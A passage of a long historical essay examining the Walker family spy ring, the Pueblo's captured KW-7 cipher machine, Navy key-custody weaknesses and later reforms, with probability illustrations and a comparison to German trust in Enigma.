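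He could probably have sold keys for later months too. According to the NSA, the Pueblo's orders in January 1968 were to hold lists up to March. A custodian with the same stock could have photographed March's list just before an exchange in January, and the Soviets would have had it in time to read March's messages on the day the Navy sent them. This is not evidence that he did so. A spy also had good reason to prefer expired lists, because the custodian had to handle them anyway to destroy them, whereas a colleague might notice him opening next month's list early.

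Clark told Whitworth's jury that diagrams and key cards together would let the Soviets "listen freely" to American communications. His remark is not evidence of how old the cards were when the Soviets received them.

Most keys probably reached Moscow months after they had expired, though an occasional batch was probably still valid for some days or weeks.

### Laura Heath's analysis of key custody

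After the arrests, the head of the FBI's Norfolk office told Howard Blum, in *Spy Ring the Untold Story of the Walker Case*, that investigators were still trying to work out how a fairly low-ranking sailor had run a spy ring for nearly two decades. US Army Major Laura Heath proposed an answer in her master's thesis at the Army's Command and General Staff College. The blog Whitecaps, which reprinted her abstract in *Master's Thesis* (2005), dates the thesis to June 2005. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System* (2009), calls it a 2001 doctoral thesis, apparently by mistake.

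Heath asked why the fleet broadcast had been "completely defenseless against one rogue sailor, acting alone". She concluded that the Navy's design of the system made it practically impossible to detect or stop a dishonest insider. Far too many people had access to the keys. Checks on personnel were cursory, often late, and relied on hunches. The audits could not have detected copying even in theory. Responsibility was spread over many organisations, which left gaps between them.

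The NSA's inventory after the Pueblo's capture listed 600 copies of some KW-7 key lists and 1,800 of others, which gives an idea of how many people had access. Every copy had a custodian, and every operator who set a machine saw at least that day's line. All copies of a list were the same, so a buyer needed only one. Suppose, for illustration, that one custodian in a thousand would sell keys given the chance. If 600 custodians each held a copy of the same list, the chance that at least one would sell it is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 45 percent. For 1,800 custodians, it is about 83 percent.

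Personnel checks could do little to stop Whitworth, who re-enlisted in the Navy to steal secrets and within months was back at Diego Garcia supervising its technical control facility. He had a good record and had held a clearance before, so a background check would have found little to object to. Walker's case was arguably worse. One reader of the thesis, commenting under Schneier (2005), took from it that Walker had forged a document in 1967 to keep his access to classified material. If that is right, one telephone call to the office that had supposedly issued the document might have ended his career before he sold anything.

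The thesis's strongest point is about audits. An audit of keys compares the number of sheets and cards with a list. Photographing a sheet doesn't change the count, so more frequent or stricter counting can't detect it. Under later Navy rules, the incoming watch supervisor and a witness had to count all the cipher material at every change of watch. They would have noticed any sheet that Walker removed, but he didn't need to remove sheets to copy them.

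A veteran writing for the U.S. Naval Cryptologic Veterans Association describes how seriously the Navy treated a missing card. He lost track of one on a mission at sea and wrote a report on the loss and the search on the way back to Pearl Harbor. Headquarters took no disciplinary action. He later learned that the Walker ring had been copying Navy keys for almost eighteen years.

Former Navy operators criticized Heath's thesis in the comments under Schneier's 2005 post. Their main complaint is that Heath treated the KW-7 as the machine that protected the fleet broadcast, when ships used the KWR-37 for that. Proc's page on the KWR-37 confirms this. Several critics had worked with the machines, including a technical controller who served from 1965 to 1969 and a technician whom the Navy had trained to maintain both types. One critic also repeated a colleague's opinion that Heath did not understand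 the systems at all.

The mistake does little to weaken her argument about custody. The controller pointed out that Walker had sold KW-37 keys too, so her security point stood. A radioman who served from 1965 to 1986 thought she had missed the technical side "by a mile" but might have identified the weaknesses in key custody well enough, although he had read only 25 pages. The colleague who judged her most harshly allowed that some of her conclusions about key distribution might be valid.

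The choice of machine matters in one way the commenters did not raise. The KWR-37 had a second secret, the CRIB board, which would have stopped an outsider who bought only cards from a clerk. It was a much weaker barrier to Walker and Whitworth, who had access throughout their careers to the rooms where the receivers stood.

### How key handling changed after 1985

According to the NSA's history, the decision to emphasise two-person control of keys, which means that nobody may be alone with them, came in 1988. Boyd, a retired Navy cryptologist who commented under Schneier's post, worked under this rule and remembers it as a "scheduling nightmare". His command kept its keys in a safe inside another safe. Half the staff had the combination to the outer safe and the other half had the combination to the inner one, so someone from each half always had to be available.

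Two-person control would have blocked the ring's basic method, in which a custodian photographed an expired key alone before destroying it. Whitworth would also have needed a colleague's help, or a very inattentive colleague, to get cards out to his van. In the illustration above, if each of the 600 copies needs two people to open the safe and one person in a thousand is dishonest, the chance that at least one copy is held only by dishonest people falls from 45 percent to about 0.06 percent. That figure assumes the pairs are formed at random. Walker recruited people he judged to be willing, and he could have tried to recruit the second keyholder too. He would then have needed two thieves at each post, either of whom could have written to the FBI, as Whitworth did.

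The Federation of American Scientists' *Operations Billet Specialty* sets out later Navy custody rules, which include a protective packaging programme for keys. Sealed packaging shows whether someone has opened a key early, so it helps protect keys that are not yet in force. It does not protect expired keys, which a custodian has already unsealed and which made up most of what the ring sold.

The NSA also pressed the Navy to put less traffic on each network, and the Navy divided its networks among four oceans. This would not have stopped Walker from copying a key list, but each list would have exposed fewer messages. The benefit is smaller when one person has the keys to many networks, as Whitworth did on the Niagara Falls.

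Walter Deeley, the NSA's head of communications security, brought back a special clearance for people who handled cipher material, which required a polygraph (lie detector) test without questions about private life. Such a test might have discouraged Whitworth from rejoining the Navy. When FBI agents asked him to take one on the day of Walker's arrest, he asked for a lawyer. The polygraph is still the reform least certain to work, since a calm liar can pass, and Walker had lied to his colleagues for years.

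Electronic distribution went furthest, because it reduced the amount of paper that anyone could photograph. The NSA promised to speed up the replacement of older machines with the new KG-84, which could receive its keys electronically. David Winters, who says he helped to bring in the new methods, says in the same comments that they threw out the old way of producing, distributing and handling keys. In one of them, over-the-air rekeying, a control station enciphers the next key and sends it by radio to the other stations on the network. Their machines decipher it with a key they already hold, so no custodian has a sheet to copy or destroy.

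With over-the-air rekeying, a control station sends new keys by radio, but someone still has to load the first key into each machine. If a spy copies that key and his employers record the radio traffic, they can decipher the next key and any later key sent the same way. Over-the-air rekeying would have left Walker with far fewer keys to steal, but a single one could have exposed more traffic than a month's key list.

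## Whether the Soviets used the captured machine with the stolen keys

In early January 1968 Walker left a KW-7 key list for the KGB, and within about three weeks North Korea, a Soviet ally, captured a KW-7. Writers on either case have linked the two events. There is good evidence that the Soviets read American messages with Walker's keys. The evidence that the machine they used came from the Pueblo is mixed, and almost everything known about the seizure counts against the idea that the Soviets arranged it to get a KW-7.

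None of the sources draws on the KGB's own cipher records. They rely on a few documents written at the time, a great deal of inference, and testimony from participants, most of it given years later and often by people with something to protect.

### Reading messages with Walker's keys

The best-known figure comes from Vitaly Yurchenko, a high-ranking KGB officer who defected to the United States in the summer of 1985, soon after Walker's arrest. Captain Esmond Smith of the US Navy, in the essay released by the CIA, quotes him as telling the FBI that Walker's information had "enabled the KGB to decipher over a million messages". Smith took the quotation from Senate subcommittee hearings published in 1986.

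Yurchenko had not worked on the case. According to Smith, the KGB briefed him on it only so that he could investigate how the Americans had caught Walker. His figure therefore came from colleagues or a file, and the FBI passed it on. His return to the Soviet Union that November also hurt his credibility, but some of what he told the Americans was true. His information led the FBI to Ronald Pelton, a former NSA employee whom a jury convicted of selling secrets to the Soviets.

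According to the NSA's internal history, released by ISCAP, Yurchenko spoke of "thousands" of people working on the material, but nobody has ever confirmed his account. In 1994 a Russian informant who said he had run the work reported that he had only 25 people, that their daily output was low, and that he knew of no other group doing the same job.

These accounts disagree much more about the number of staff than about the number of messages. A million messages over the seventeen and a half years of Walker's spying is about 155 a day, or six for each of 25 people. The machine deciphers messages once someone has plugged in the day's cables, so a small office could have done the deciphering, but it could not have translated and studied everything the keys would open. The NSA estimated that two months of superseded keys from the Pueblo exposed some 117,000 messages, and at that rate it would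 take about seventeen months to reach a million. Smith thought Yurchenko's figure was well below the number the Soviets could have intercepted and read. The NSA's historians thought the Soviet bureaucracy might have used only a fraction of what was available.

Solomatin told Earley in the interview published by Crime Library that for "seventeen years we were able to read your cables!" He also said that a different directorate from his own handled ciphers, so he probably had not seen this himself.

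The KGB's behavior is better evidence that the Soviets could use the keys. It paid Walker more than a million dollars and kept buying keys from him for seventeen years. The historian John Prados writes in *John Walker Spy Ring and the U.S. Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (reprinted by USNI News, 2014) that in 1968 the KGB handed the case to its new Sixteenth Directorate, its counterpart to the NSA. This is an inference, but a spy service probably would not do all this for keys it could not use.

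It is less clear how quickly the Soviets used the keys. Smith thought that many of the messages were months old by the time the Soviets deciphered them, and that their tactical value was therefore questionable. This fits Walker's claim, reported by Prados, that the KGB never pressed him for current or future keys and refused when he offered more frequent deliveries after his retirement. Walker had good reason to make his keys sound harmless. But his claim is plausible, because a service that mainly wanted to study how the US Navy worked could wait, and each extra delivery was another chance for the FBI to catch him.

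Some evidence suggests the Soviets used the keys faster. Prados writes that the list Walker brought to the embassy in October 1967 gave the following month's settings for the KL-47, so if the KGB had the right rotors, it could in principle have read some KL-47 messages that November on the day the Navy sent them. Prados adds that it is still unclear whether the KGB had any immediate use for the list. Smith reports that Soviet intelligence ships began to appear exactly where and when they needed to be to watch American exercises and weapons tests. Old keys could explain this if the Navy planned its exercises many months ahead. Otherwise the Soviets must have had some current keys or another source, and careless talk ashore would have been enough to explain some of the ships' appearances.

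Nobody outside the former KGB knows which messages the Soviets read. Rear Admiral William Studeman, a former director of naval intelligence, testified that the messages probably included intelligence reports, naval plans, and the locations and operations of ships.

### Where the Soviets got a KW-7

The firmest statement that the Soviets used the Pueblo's machine comes from the NSA. In the volume released by ISCAP, its historians wrote that there was no direct evidence but "ample indirect evidence" that the North Koreans' KW-7 went to a research center south of Moscow. They presumed the Soviets used it there to read taped messages as Walker's keys arrived. The released copy does not describe the indirect evidence, and censors removed the passage just before the claim. The historians may have relied on an intercepted message or an informant's report, or just as easily on the same circumstances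 that outsiders know about.

Another NSA history, written in 1992, does not settle whether the Soviets used the machine with the keys, though it is sometimes quoted as if it did. According to Unredacted (2013), the blog of a private archive that collects declassified documents, the NSA wrote that the Soviets "had everything they needed" to read certain naval communications. This describes what the Soviets could do, and NSA historians could have inferred it from Walker's keys and the Pueblo's losses alone. Unredacted itself describes the Soviets as having "possibly" had access to the ship's equipment.

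Prados gives the fullest public case, and it consists of three events:

- Within two days of the seizure, an aircraft flew from North Korea to Moscow with almost 800 pounds of cargo.
- The KGB sent a team of experts to Wonsan, where the North Koreans had taken the ship.
- American intelligence detected the transmission of an enormous fax to Moscow.

Prados presumes that the cargo came from the Pueblo and that the fax contained the manuals for her cipher machines. His source for the flight is Mitchell Lerner's history of the incident. *Spy Ship Pueblo* (Prados and Cheevers 2014) uses the same source, dates the flight to "a few days" after the seizure, and notes that officials only speculated about what was aboard. The two accounts are therefore one piece of evidence. The cargo could have been a cipher machine or several hundred pounds of captured documents.

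The fax fits the other evidence better. North Korean interrogators showed prisoners pages from the KW-7 manuals, so they needed to keep the originals, and a fax would have given Moscow a copy. The North Koreans also kept the cipher machines out of sight, which would make sense if the machines had already left the country.

American reports from later in 1968 describe the North Koreans working on the ship themselves. According to Station HYPO, the CIA reported in August that North Korean divers had recovered gear the crew threw overboard. In September the agency's director, Richard Helms, told Congress that the North Koreans had probably finished exploiting the ship's equipment. By then they had moved the Pueblo north to Najin, a port near the Soviet border. That would have made Soviet visits easier, but it doesn't show that there were any.

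Crypto Museum calls it "logical to assume" that North Korea handed over the machine to the Soviets. The historian Sergey Radchenko, in *The Soviet Union and the North Korean Seizure of the USS Pueblo*, describes North Korean leader Kim Il Sung as treating the Soviet Union like a cow to be milked for weapons and money. Handing over a cipher machine that he could not use to read anything himself would have pleased his supplier without giving up much. But Kim did not share everything. Radchenko found that the North Koreans refused to tell Moscow about their talks with the Americans over the crew, and that the Soviets had to get transcripts from the American side.

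### Other routes to the same machine

The Soviets did not necessarily need the Pueblo to get a KW-7. The NSA already presumed that an enemy had obtained four of the machines in Southeast Asia, and Radchenko notes that the Soviets were then giving North Vietnam unprecedented military and economic aid. The argument that a grateful ally would pass on a captured machine applies equally to North Vietnam and North Korea. Direct evidence is lacking in both cases, and nobody has traced any of the four machines to Moscow.

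Earley asked Solomatin whether the North Koreans had supplied a KW-7. Solomatin neither confirmed nor denied it. He said the question was "really of no importance" because Walker and Whitworth had sold the KGB the technical drawings it needed to build one. His answer is weaker support for the rival explanation than it appears, because he was repeating American findings. His stated sources for the drawings were Earley's own book and what Walker had admitted to the FBI.

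Whitworth did not begin stealing until 1975. If his drawings were the first the Soviets received, Walker's keys for the KW-7 would have been useless to them for seven years, unless they had the machine from somewhere else. Whether they used the Pueblo's machine therefore matters most for the years before Whitworth. Laura Heath's thesis on the fleet broadcast covers those years, from 1967 to 1975, according to the abstract that Schneier reprinted.

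Walker could have filled the gap. He had qualified to maintain cipher equipment in 1963, so he knew the repair manuals and probably had access to some. According to Station HYPO's summary of *Act of War*, Jack Cheevers's book on the Pueblo, the NSA issued a modified KW-7 with new manuals after the seizure, and Walker promptly sold the Soviets a copy of the manuals. If this is true, the KGB needed Walker's help even if it had the Pueblo's machine, because a KW-7 captured in January 1968 would not have matched the modified ones.

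According to Prados, Walker claimed that the Soviets had advised him to avoid maintenance manuals. If true, this would be among the best evidence that they already had the machine, because a service with keys to a machine it did not understand would surely have asked for the manual first. But Cheevers's account contradicts this claim, and blaming the Pueblo suited Walker's defense.

| Possible source of the KW-7's logic | When the Soviets could have had it | Evidence that it reached them |
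|---|---|---|
| Machines lost in Southeast Asia | before 1968 | inference only |
| The Pueblo's machines and manuals | from late January 1968 | a flight and a fax with unconfirmed contents; the NSA's undisclosed "indirect evidence" |
| Manual for the modified KW-7, from Walker | some time after the seizure | Cheevers's account |
| Diagrams and manuals from Whitworth | 1975 or later | evidence at Whitworth's trial |

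Something from the Pueblo's cipher room seems more likely than not to have reached Moscow in 1968, most probably copies of the manuals. It is less certain that the Soviets used a KW-7 from the ship to read their recordings. Cheevers, who studied the case closely, concluded that it is still unclear whether the Soviets combined Walker's material with the ship's.

### Whether the Soviets ordered the seizure

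On 28 March 1999 the History Channel broadcast a documentary which concluded that North Korea had attacked the Pueblo at the Soviet Union's behest, solely to obtain a working KW-7. Chris Christensen, in *Review of Act of War*, quotes the ship's veterans as saying that this conclusion rested on an interview with Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general. Several crew members had given interviews for the programme, and the veterans say the ending astonished them. Lloyd Bucher, who had commanded the ship, published a rebuttal, *The KW-7 and John Walker*, in 2001.

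Kalugin's account is worth considering because he was Solomatin's deputy and managed Walker. But he served in Washington from 1965 to 1970, according to a biographical note from the University of Delaware, so he was well placed to know what Walker was selling but not what Moscow was asking of Pyongyang. He may have heard about that later, when he headed the KGB's foreign counterintelligence, or he may have made the same inference as others. Bucher and his crew could say who attacked and questioned them, but they were no better placed to know what passed between the two governments.

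Some of President Johnson's advisers suspected the same as soon as the news reached Washington. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, thought it "clear" that the Soviets had known in advance, and Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, suggested that they wanted the ship's electronics. But in a joint memorandum dated 28 January, published by Prados and Cheevers, the CIA, the State Department and the Pentagon's intelligence agency judged that the North Koreans had "apparently acted independently".

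The Soviet records that Radchenko found support the analysts. Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, complained to the North Korean ambassador that his government had learned about the Pueblo only from the press, and asked for "full trust and frankness" in future. Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, told the Central Committee in April 1968 that the seizure was "unusually harsh" by international standards. He had reason to dislike the precedent, since Soviet ships freely monitored US communications off the American coast.

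The seizure also risked drawing the Soviets into a war. On 31 January Kim wrote to Kosygin that he counted on Soviet help if the Americans attacked, as the two countries' 1961 treaty provided. Moscow summoned him for consultations, but he declined to come. On 26 February Brezhnev told the North Korean defense minister that the treaty was purely defensive, that the Soviets opposed starting a war, and that Kim should settle the Pueblo affair quickly by political means.

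Kim's government still did not defer to Moscow in December 1968. According to the Wilson Center's *The Pueblo Hostage Crisis*, the Soviet ambassador's own record from that month shows North Korean officials informing him of the coming deal over the crew without asking his permission.

The main weakness of Radchenko's case is that he worked in the archives of the foreign ministry and the Communist Party, not those of the KGB. Brezhnev is unlikely to have described a secret KGB operation to the whole Central Committee. Kosygin's complaint is harder to dismiss. He made it to the ambassador of the government that would have carried out the request, and he had no reason to pretend unless the ambassador didn't know about the request either. The KGB would also have had to provoke the United States without the knowledge of its own political leaders.

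The dates leave little room for such a plan. Walker first handed over KW-7 keys in early January, and the Pueblo sailed from Japan that same month. According to Prados and Cheevers, a North Korean submarine chaser passed close to her on 21 January without showing any hostile intent. Two trawlers circled her the next day, and the attack came on the 23rd. The North Korean navy seems to have been deciding what to do about an unfamiliar ship it had found, rather than waiting for her.

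Seizing a ship was also a bad way to get a cipher machine secretly. The KGB went to great lengths to protect Walker. After a public attack on an American vessel, the NSA knew it had lost the KW-7 and had reason to replace the machine, which would have made Walker's KW-7 keys useless. The KGB would also have had to explain to Pyongyang why it suddenly wanted a KW-7.

Radchenko thinks Kim had enough motives of his own for the seizure. North Korean commandos had failed to assassinate the South Korean president two days earlier, and Kim may have wanted to distract attention from that. Radchenko returned to the subject fifty years after the event in *We will fight them to the last man*, and judged it most likely that Kim simply wanted to raise tension in Korea, which helped him justify his rule. Radchenko describes the seizure as a surprise to both Moscow and Beijing.

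Kalugin could still be right that the Soviets profited from the seizure. An ally who acts without permission can send over the loot afterwards.

### B-52 raids and the Son Tay camp

Some of the gravest charges against Walker concern the Vietnam War. Kalugin claimed that Walker's information had helped the North Vietnamese, and others have claimed that warnings from Moscow let North Vietnam anticipate B-52 strikes and naval air operations. Walker certainly had access to relevant keys for a time. He served in the combat zone aboard the USS Niagara Falls in the early 1970s, and the keys he sold included some for the Nestor voice equipment.

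Solomatin denied the charge in his interview with Earley, published by Crime Library. He had become one of the deputy chiefs who had to approve any KGB transfer of intelligence to an ally. He said the Soviets shared little, and only in very general terms, because a leak might have exposed Walker. He obviously did not want to be blamed for the deaths of American airmen, and he cannot vouch for the months before his promotion. Still, his reasoning is sound, and Prados calls it "inescapable".

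The delays in Walker's deliveries are stronger evidence against the charge than Solomatin's word. Prados notes that for one delivery in 1972, Walker had to fly from Vietnam to the United States, visit home briefly as cover, and rejoin his ship in Hong Kong. A key delivered this way could reveal what the Americans had bombed months earlier. The North Vietnamese might have learned from it how the Americans planned their raids, but they could not have used it to anticipate a particular raid unless Walker had copied the key before it came into force. In addition, the B-52s belonged to the Air Force, and Walker had access to the Navy's networks.

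The case of Son Tay is weaker still. In November 1970 American commandos raided this prison camp in North Vietnam and found no prisoners. In his CIA essay, Smith misdates the raid to 1969, writes that the North Vietnamese had evacuated the camp several weeks before, and asks whether the Soviets had read about the plan and warned them. He acknowledges that the Soviets might not have risked such a source to help an ally, and that Hanoi may have had its own intelligence. Walker was also badly placed that year to provide the current keys that such a warning would have needed. He was teaching at the radioman school in San Diego, where, according to Prados, he saw fewer secret documents and had to work from a classified library.

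### Estimates of the damage

American officials' estimates of the harm grew quickly in 1985. A month after the arrests, Admiral James Watkins, the head of the Navy, declared the problem "bounded" and said the Navy could leave it behind. Smith writes that Yurchenko's debriefing that summer ended this confidence. Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, concluded that the Soviets had made significant gains in naval warfare because of Walker. Studeman told the court that the spying had "powerful war-winning implications for the Soviet side". Solomatin quoted that phrase to Earley with some pride while discussing Walker's value in an interview published by Crime Library. An expert witness at Whitworth's trial said the damage could tilt "the very strategic balance on which our survival as a nation depends".

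Studeman and the trial expert were addressing courts on behalf of the prosecution. They may still have been right, but nobody expected them to stress the delays and the wasted material. The NSA's historians, who were not arguing a case, still judged the Walker ring almost certainly the most lucrative espionage operation the Soviets ever had.

These estimates also mix losses from deciphered messages with losses from stolen documents. Besides keys, the ring sold operational orders, war plans, technical manuals and intelligence digests, and by Prados's count Walker's son Michael alone copied more than 1,500 documents. Weinberger listed weapons and sensor data, tactics and training among Moscow's gains, all of which could have come as easily from photographed documents as from deciphered radio messages. The NSA thought the ring had probably compromised the network of underwater microphones that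 tracked Soviet submarines, and it could have done so through either documents or keys. Smith thought the worst harm was that the Soviet Navy learned how far behind it was in technology and doctrine, and where the next American weapons and sensors were heading. Solomatin similarly valued Walker's material for helping the Soviets understand, over time, how the American military thought.

So the large estimates do not measure what the Soviets gained by deciphering messages, still less what they gained from the Pueblo's machine.

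### What the Soviets would have lacked without the Pueblo

The captured KL-47 probably helped the Soviets very little, since they almost certainly knew its logic already and could get its rotor wiring from Walker.

The fleet broadcast is a more interesting case, although most of the argument about the Pueblo concerns the KW-7. To read it, the Soviets needed Walker's cards, the logic of the KWR-37 receiver and the wiring of its insert board. The Pueblo's damaged receivers could have supplied the logic and the wiring. The ship was not the only possible source, since Walker worked in rooms with the receivers and Whitworth later photographed KWR-37 manuals, but it may well have been the best one before 1975.

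The ship also carried keys for the Top Secret special intelligence network, and Walker's ring could not have supplied these. If the North Koreans passed on the key lists for November, December and January, and the Soviets had recorded that network's traffic, the Soviets could have read almost three months of its messages. The NSA wrote in its February 1969 report that, without the old keys, the risk to any American traffic other than the printed messages aboard would have been "negligible". That was about right for this network but wrong for the ordinary Navy networks, because Walker was selling their keys.

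The Pueblo's KW-7s would mainly have let the Soviets read messages sooner. If no captured KW-7 had reached Moscow from anywhere, Walker had sold no manuals, and the Soviets could not have built a copy until Whitworth's drawings arrived in the second half of the 1970s, they would have lost whatever use they could make of messages only a few months old, including any from the Vietnam War. They could still have read those messages later if someone in Moscow had kept both the tapes and Walker's photographs of the key lists.

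## Why the risk to the keys was misjudged and the leak went unnoticed

By the end of January 1968, North Korea had a KW-7, and a man was selling the keys to its ally, the Soviet Union. If the North Koreans shared the machine, or the Soviets had another, the result was a joint compromise, with machine and keys in the same hands. The NSA had reasoned correctly that a captured machine is useless without the key. But this gave no idea of how likely an enemy was to get the key, which depended partly on how many people had access to it.

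### The chance that someone would sell

Suppose, using invented figures, that 2,000 people have access to a network's keys and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of starting to sell them. The chance that nobody starts in a given year is 0.99999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 98 percent. Over 17 years, roughly as long as Walker spied, it falls to 0.99999³⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 71 percent, which leaves about a 29 percent chance of at least one seller.

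If the enemy already has the machine, the 29 percent chance of losing the keys is also the chance of losing both. An official could easily underestimate this by multiplying 29 percent by the chance of losing a machine. If he put that chance at 5 percent, he would get about 1.4 percent. That would be a fair estimate before any machine had gone missing, provided the two losses were independent. After a capture, the loss of the machine is certain, so the estimate makes the danger look twenty times smaller than it is.

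In its reports on the Pueblo, the NSA called the threat minimal without making this calculation or estimating how likely a key was to leak. Its own design rule pointed to the right method, since engineers who assume that an enemy will capture the machine are setting the probability of capture at 1. Even as a forecast of capture, 5 percent would have been far too low for a machine in long service. In a second volume of his NSA lectures, dated July 1981, David Boak reported evidence that an enemy had obtained about half of the types of cipher equipment then in use.

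The chance that someone sells a key depends heavily on how many people share it. Boak wrote that the NSA felt comfortable with networks of 250 to 400 holders, but it had tolerated a few with more than 2,000, and one KW-7 system with 4,900 copies of its key. At the invented rate, and counting only one person per copy, the chance of a seller within 17 years is about 4 percent for 250 holders and 57 percent for 4,900. Boak admitted that the agency had never had a "hard statistical probability", and that its reasons for accepting the larger networks were sometimes "tortured". Customers were asking it to measure things like the integrity of its people, which he thought nobody could measure.

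### Why the two losses were linked

Multiplying two probabilities is valid only if the events are independent, and these weren't, because the Soviet Union was the main buyer of both the machines and the keys. Boak described an intense Soviet effort to acquire American cipher equipment and to subvert people with access to it. He passed on a report that the Soviets had offered $50,000 for a speech cipher device called PARKHILL.

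Often a single person could sell both a machine's design and its key lists. Rijmenants (2025), in *History TSEC/KL-7*, counts two major breaches of the KL-7 family in the 1960s, and in each an American warrant officer sold both. An enemy who bought from such a person did not need to capture anything.

An enemy who holds a machine can also afford to pay more for each key, because the key lets them read the matching recordings straight away. The evidence for this is indirect. The Soviets, who probably knew how the KL-47 worked, had gone after its key lists and rotors and ignored the machine. Their payments to Joseph Helmich, one of the two warrant officers, are also suggestive. *Agent Says Spy Suspect Told of Secrets Sale* (1981) reports an FBI agent's testimony that Helmich first asked the Soviets for $20,000 for a teletype message he had rescued from a bag of papers awaiting burning. They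 gave him about $1,000. His later deliveries, which included manuals and a parts list for the KL-7, brought him $15,000 to $20,000 each. The rise may reflect the Soviets' growing trust in him as much as the value of the goods.

The Pueblo added another link, because the publications captured with her described who held which keys and where the Navy stocked reserves. If the capture had only doubled each person's chance of selling in the example above, the risk over 17 years would have risen from 29 to 49 percent.

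A capture can also make keys safer by alarming their owner into guarding them better. After the Pueblo was captured, the NSA replaced the keys the ship had carried. But the reform most likely to have stopped Walker, a renewed emphasis on two-person control among the Navy's custodians, came only in 1988. So the alarm seems to have done little to offset the added temptation.

### What changing the keys achieved

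Changing the key limits what an enemy gains from a single theft. The Navy printed a month's settings on a sheet, so a photograph of one sheet would expose one month of traffic. On a network that ran for 17 years, that would be one month in 204, or about half of one percent of the traffic.

A custodian who photographs every key list exposes all 204 months. Changing the key every hour would make the lists longer, but he could still photograph them. The NSA replaced the Pueblo's keys quickly and thoroughly, which protected the Navy from North Korea but not from Walker, who could copy the replacements. In the essay released by the CIA, Smith makes the same point about changing the whole cipher system, because Walker and Whitworth would have passed on the new one as well.

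Boak explained that the longer a key exists, the more chances there are for someone to lose or steal it, and that the NSA set its cryptoperiods partly for this reason. The agency had also devised a model that let it accept a larger network if keys changed more often. This trade-off is reasonable when the danger is a lost or stolen key list, but bad when the danger is that a holder will sell the keys. Doubling the number of holders nearly doubles the chance of having a seller among them, while halving the cryptoperiod does not halve what a seller can take.

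Frequent key changes did force a seller to keep making deliveries. At about two a year, Walker must have made around 35. If each had carried a 2 percent chance of arrest (another invented figure), he would have had roughly an even chance of avoiding arrest throughout. The delay between deliveries also mattered for messages that go out of date quickly. Boak's example was the KI-1A, a device that identifies friendly aircraft by radio. Nearly 6,000 copies of its key were in circulation, but the NSA did not care who had the key one minute after it expired, because an enemy could use it only to pose as a friend. Naval plans and intelligence reports keep their value for much longer, and a stolen file of model weights may keep its value for years, encrypted under a key that nobody can change.

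By 1981 the NSA was trying to make it harder for insiders to sell keys by reducing the number of keys that people could handle. Its new VINSON speech equipment could receive keys by radio, and some of Boak's colleagues remembered the idea as a response to the "subversion of cleared individuals". The plan was for one key-loading device to serve ten or more sets. But after forty years of instructions never to leave a key in an unattended machine, users erased their sets every night and reloaded them in the morning. They ordered about 46,000 loading devices for some 140,000 sets. They also needed tens of thousands of rolls of key tape, each with a month's settings. Because users followed a rule meant to prevent careless loss, there were again many keys that a dishonest user could copy.

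### The comparison with Enigma

Smith's essay compares the US Navy's trust in its ciphers with the German navy's trust in Enigma, its Second World War cipher machine. The Germans also changed their keys often and gave different networks different keys. The British got an Enigma from the Poles in August 1939 and later captured more equipment and key settings from German ships and submarines. From the spring of 1941, the British read the U-boats' operational messages and steered convoys away from the submarines.

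In late 1941, German codebreakers were locating convoys for Admiral Karl Doenitz, who commanded the U-boats, but too many of the U-boats he sent after them found no ships, according to a longer version of Smith's article published by the U.S. Naval Institute. Doenitz asked whether the British were reading his messages. The head of naval intelligence assured him, after repeated checks, that nobody could break the ciphers. The Germans instead blamed spies in occupied France and restricted who could know the U-boats' movements. When the Allies attacked tanker submarines at their secret meeting points in early 1943, the Germans again searched for agents. At the end of the war, Doenitz still didn't know that the British had been reading his messages.

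Smith gives several reasons for this blindness, and finds a counterpart to most of them in the American case:

- **Confidence in the system.** The Germans had found British codes difficult early in the war and assumed the British would have the same trouble with theirs. The NSA considered most of the fleet's ciphers secure, and believed its rules for handling keys were adequate if everyone followed them.
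- **Other explanations.** Radar, air reconnaissance and spies could account for Allied successes at sea. Loose talk and predictable routines could account for what the Soviets knew.
- **A careful enemy.** The British invented cover stories for operations based on deciphered messages, and the Soviets probably kept knowledge of Walker to a small circle.
- **Investigators with a stake.** The German service that looked into Doenitz's worries also supplied the ciphers. Smith suspects that the NSA had a similar bias.
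- **Cost.** Replacing the ciphers of an entire navy would have been hugely expensive, and hard to justify without proof.

Smith thinks a wish to believe underlies all of these, and he quotes a historian's remark that the Germans trusted Enigma "because they wanted to believe it was secure".

The comparison fits the psychology better than the ciphers. The British combined captured keys with mathematical attacks on Enigma, so a thorough enough German review might have found a flaw in the machine. Smith himself thinks the American ciphers probably were as strong as the NSA believed. If someone had shared Doenitz's suspicions and asked the NSA to re-examine the KW-7, its analysts could have checked it honestly and correctly reported that it was sound, while Walker went on photographing key lists.

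Early in 1942 the Germans issued a new Enigma key for their U-boats, apparently as part of routine development, and locked the British out of U-boat messages for ten months. A similar change in the US Navy would have achieved much less, because the Soviets' source would have had access to the new system.

Cost is a weaker explanation than Smith suggests. The Navy would have needed hard evidence to justify replacing every machine in the fleet, but it could have made selling keys more difficult without replacing any. It could have reduced the number of key holders, or required a second person in the room when a custodian handled the lists. These measures would have been a nuisance, but far less expensive than a new cipher system.

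It is also hard to show that the NSA was biased. In his 1981 lectures, Boak spoke frankly to the agency's own staff about sold keys. He warned against a "fool's paradise" of good rules and comforting beliefs about the Soviets, and he too made the comparison with Enigma, though his immediate criticism was of colleagues who let technical standards slip to save money and time. At least one person inside the NSA was willing to question its assumptions. He doesn't seem to have known about Walker, and he could not say how to discover such a man.

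A navy can discover such a leak, as the British did. German codebreakers were reading one of the Royal Navy's main ciphers, and Doenitz had used their work to direct U-boats since October 1941. British naval intelligence worked this out and replaced the cipher in June 1943, some twenty months later. It took that long even with the British reading German messages, which would help to reveal what the Germans knew. The Americans had no comparable view of Soviet naval intelligence. Boak recalled that around 1971 the NSA's ignorance about hostile interception was becoming an embarrassment. Until then the agency had put only a few man-years of occasional effort into the subject.

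### Warning signs and other explanations

Smith reports several signs that the Soviets knew too much: their intelligence ships turned up at exercises and weapons tests, they reacted with unexpected calm to American operations near their coasts, and their ships, submarines and aircraft improved faster than American analysts had predicted. Richard Haver, a naval intelligence analyst who became deputy director, felt from the early 1970s that "something was wrong". He sometimes wondered privately about the ciphers but had no proof. The account of his doubts comes from a book John Barron published after Walker's arrest, when it was easy to see which suspicions had been right.

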